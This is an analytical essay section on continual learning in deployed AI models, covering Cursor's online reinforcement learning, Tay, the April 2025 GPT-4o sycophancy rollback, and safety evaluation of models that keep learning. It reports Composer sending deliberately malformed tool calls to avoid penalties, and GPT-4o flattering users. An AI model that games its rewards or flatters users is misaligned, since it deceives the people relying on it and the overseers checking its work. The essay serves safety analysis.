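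*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) says today's language models are largely static because of forgetting. It warns that a model that kept learning could also lose its safety training, either by accident or because malicious users fed it bad data. Developers also have an institutional reason to keep weights fixed. In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that the main drawback of continual learning in deployment is "loss of certification", because every test report refers to one exact set of weights.

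Researchers disagree about how hard forgetting will be to solve. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls it "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, was less confident in September 2026, when he named a failure to solve continual learning as one reason AI might not have transformed the world by 2036 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*).

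### Which products learn from live use?

In December 2025, Wilf-Townsend wrote that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that could update itself through everyday use. Specialised products had come closer. The clearest published accounts are from Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI models.

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described how the company trained it on users' reactions. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and each suggestion a user accepted or rejected was a piece of feedback. In a simplified version of the method, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and silence earns nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

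0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so training teaches the model to speak up only when that chance is above 25%. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to send out new weights and collect the data for the next update. It reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

In March 2026 Cursor applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the new version and deploys it if it passes. In a comparison conducted with users, the improved version's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. However, Cursor gives five hours as the fastest rate ("as often as every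 five hours") and doesn't say how many versions fail the tests.

Cursor still makes separate releases, but they are hours apart instead of months. Each is trained on people's reactions to the one before, so *T* and *L* are both very short. The training signal mostly reflects whether code is useful, so any cultural effect would appear in how programmers work before it appeared in how people speak.

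Composer also learned things Cursor didn't want. At first the company threw away examples in which the model called a tool, such as a command to read a file, in the wrong format. Composer learned to send deliberately broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a penalty. Later it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor fixed both problems by changing the rewards.

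Other methods remain experimental. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built a service that updates an AI agent's weights during deployment and replays its past attempts. On the one task they tested, this caused less forgetting than putting the same experience in the prompt. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Downes (2026) describes a paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues in which a model repaired a damaged version of itself by adjusting its own weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared several approaches and found that reinforcement learning during use adapted best to changed facts but was sensitive to unreliable rewards.

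### Tay and the flattering GPT-4o

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot for people aged 18 to 24. It began posting racist messages and denying the Holocaust, and Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours, according to BBC's *Tay*. Peter Lee, the company's head of research, blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people".

People often cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a warning about models that learn from users, though nobody outside Microsoft knows how much it learned. PCWorld reported that Microsoft's Peter Lee did not explain how the attack worked. Many people believed that users had told Tay to "repeat after me" and that it added the phrases to its vocabulary. If Tay only repeated the phrases, its weights may not have changed at all. Either way, a small organised group changed what everyone else saw in less than a day.

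OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a better-documented case of feedback going wrong. It wasn't continual learning, because OpenAI trained the new weights before releasing them. But *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

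| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April 2025 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Finished releasing it |
| Sunday 27 April | Saw that the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company's automated tests of the update had looked good, and the small group of users who tried it had liked it. Some expert testers felt it was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

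Cursor argues that real users make it harder for a model to exploit its rewards, because they are trying to get things done and notice when the model isn't helping. This is plausible for code, which either works or doesn't, but less so for flattery, because the users being flattered may be the ones pressing thumbs-up. OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and continual learning would make short-term feedback the easiest kind to use.

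### Fresher models, slower people

If a model learns from text as people write it, the mismatch caused by stale data almost disappears for anything the live data cover. The model would know this month's slang and might also know Vietnam's current provinces.

Continual learning wouldn't necessarily shrink the gap between people's habits and the model. It would replace the jump at each release with a steady drift, so the speed of that drift would replace *J*/*T* in the earlier formula for the gap, *J*τ/*T*. If the model changed as much over a year as before, people would be just as far behind on average. They would no longer have to adjust suddenly, but no version would stay the same long enough for them to learn it fully. They might also find it harder to say what they had lost than the people who protested when GPT-4o disappeared.

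Continual learning would make oscillation from stale data very unlikely. With constant updating and no data lag, the minimal model returns smoothly to the baseline however strong the correction (any negative *k*). Even with a five-hour lag, if culture takes three months to respond, the correction would have to be nearly 700 times the deviation for the swings to grow. People could still produce cycles of fashion among themselves, as the hipsters in Touboul's model do.

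### Who leads when the model is faster?

The side that changes more slowly can lead by committing to its behavior, which leaves the other side to adapt. If a model adapted within hours, people would become the slower side. Users could then keep writing vague requests, because the model would probably learn to interpret them before users learned to write more carefully.

Most people wouldn't notice that they were leading, but organised groups might, and they could use it to steer the model. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, 10,000 of whom rate one answer each on a typical day. If 2,000 other users agree to rate five answers a day in the same direction, then 0.2% of users supply half of all the ratings. Counting each person only once would still leave the group with a sixth.

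Faster updates would also help such a group adjust its tactics. With releases two months apart, its members have to wait weeks to see whether their campaign worked. If the model updated every few hours, they could see the result the same day. But once they stopped campaigning and ordinary feedback took over, their influence on the model would fade just as quickly, unless other people had picked up the new behaviour by then.

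Developers would keep some influence. The rule that turns feedback into rewards can stay the same through hundreds of updates, and it then becomes the slow part of the system. A developer whose post-training always adds extra uses of a phrase would steer people just as far with hourly updates as with releases months apart. Cursor's users get new weights within hours, but the reward changes only when someone at the company changes it.

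### How much faster is runaway?

Constant updating is the extreme case of frequent releases, which speed up runaway in the minimal model. With no data lag, a deviation then grows continuously at the rate (*k* − 1)/τ, so it doubles in

τ ln 2/(*k* − 1)

With τ = 3 months and *k* = 1.2, that is about 10 months, compared with about 46 months for yearly releases. The next table adds schedules closer to those of 2026, with and without a four-month data lag.

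| Releases | Doubling time with fresh data | Doubling time with four-month-old data |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 46 months | 49 months |
| Every two months | 15 months | 30 months |
| Every month | 13 months | 28 months |
| Constant updating | 10 months | 26 months |

Releasing models more often has already removed much of the delay. The row for releases every two months is closest to recent flagship models, and the data lag now causes most of the delay that remains. With releases every two months and four-month-old data, the doubling time is 30 months. Constant updating without fresher data would only cut it to 26 months. Fresh data would cut it to 15 months even without continual learning, and both together would cut it to 10.

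These numbers matter only if *k* is above 1, and nobody has measured *k*. If *k* is between 0 and 1, continual learning makes deviations fade faster. Continual learning could also change *k* itself. Live data come only from people who use the model, while web text also includes people who don't, so if a model learned mainly from its users, more of its training data would reflect its own habits. Ratings could raise *k* too, if people prefer answers that agree with them.

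### What a fixed release is good for

A released model stays the same while testers examine it. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses an imaginary programming assistant to show how continual learning could change this. The assistant refuses dangerous requests when evaluators test it. After release, some users object to refusals, many of them for good reasons. If the assistant learns from what satisfies people, it gradually refuses less, even though nobody has attacked it, and the test report no longer describes how it behaves.

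*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) shows that a model can pass safety tests and still become unsafe after a single training step on harmless data.

A release also has a date, and the podcast study of "delve" depended on one. If a model had picked up the word gradually while people were picking it up from the model, researchers would have had no clear break to look for. They would have needed an experiment, such as giving some users a frozen copy of the model for six months while others used the version that learns.

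Finally, the developer can restore an earlier version. OpenAI did so within days in April 2025, because it still had the old weights and knew which update had caused the trouble. A company that updated continuously could also save old versions, but if a fault had built up over months, restoring a version from before it began would also discard months of useful learning.

*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of continual reinforcement learning, replies that fixed models aren't as safe as they look. The world around them changes, so they either get worse or need people to step in, and both carry risks. This is the mismatch argument applied to safety. A test result can become outdated when either the model or the world changes.

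### Tested batches and limits on learning

Developers can find a middle ground between a frozen model and one that changes with every conversation by collecting what the model has learned, testing it and releasing it as a batch, as Cursor does. They then regain a fixed version to test, a dated record of each change and an earlier version to restore.

*RADE* (2026) proposes running each updated model on the same set of requests and measuring how often its outcome, such as answering or refusing, differs from the previous version's. *RADE* notes that this misses changes in the content of the answers, so developers need other tests for those.

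Comparing each version only with the one before can also miss slow drift. Suppose the model can either answer or refuse, and each five-hour update reverses its choice on a random 0.1% of requests. Each update would look harmless, but after a year, or 1,752 updates, the model would make a different choice from the original on about 48% of requests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may move from the version that evaluators tested, and testing it again when it reaches the limit.

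Updating a model in frequent batches does little to restore the difference in speed between models and culture. People can't adapt to a version that lasts five hours, so it can't lead them the way a model that lasts two months can. Tests also can't catch problems that nobody has thought to test for, as OpenAI found with sycophancy.

Another approach is to limit what live data can change. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proposes filtering out the training examples that most weaken a model's safety training. Liu and colleagues limit how far each weight can move. Many released models store each weight as one of 16 rounded values, and their method allows only updates that leave each weight rounding to the same value. Removing the update then restores the original model exactly. Their models learned 83–99% of a collection of real facts this way. But the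 updated model behaves differently from the original, so Liu and colleagues don't claim that old test results still apply to it. The model also runs out of room for new learning unless the developer releases a new base model.

A developer could also let some parts of a model learn while others stay fixed. According to Transformer, Google's Nested Learning design has fast layers that update immediately and slow layers that stay stable, although the largest model built with it had only about 1.3 billion weights. If a model's vocabulary could change daily while its values stayed fixed between releases, people would lead changes in vocabulary and the developer could still lead changes in values. Nobody yet knows how to separate vocabulary from values cleanly. Fixed values would also go out of date, and *Beyond Static Models* (2026) argues that developers need to keep updating a model's standards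 of behaviour because cultural norms and regulations change.

The simplest limit is to make the model learn slowly. Suppose it always has fresh data but closes the gap between its habits and the culture's gradually, with its own response time. With *k* = 1.2 and τ = 3 months, a deviation doubles in about 22 months if the model's response time is 3 months, and in about 54 months if it is 12. The slower model slows runaway as much as yearly releases do, even though its weights change constantly. But when culture drifts steadily, that model is also 12 months behind it, so slowing runaway this way means giving up the freshness that made continual learning attractive.
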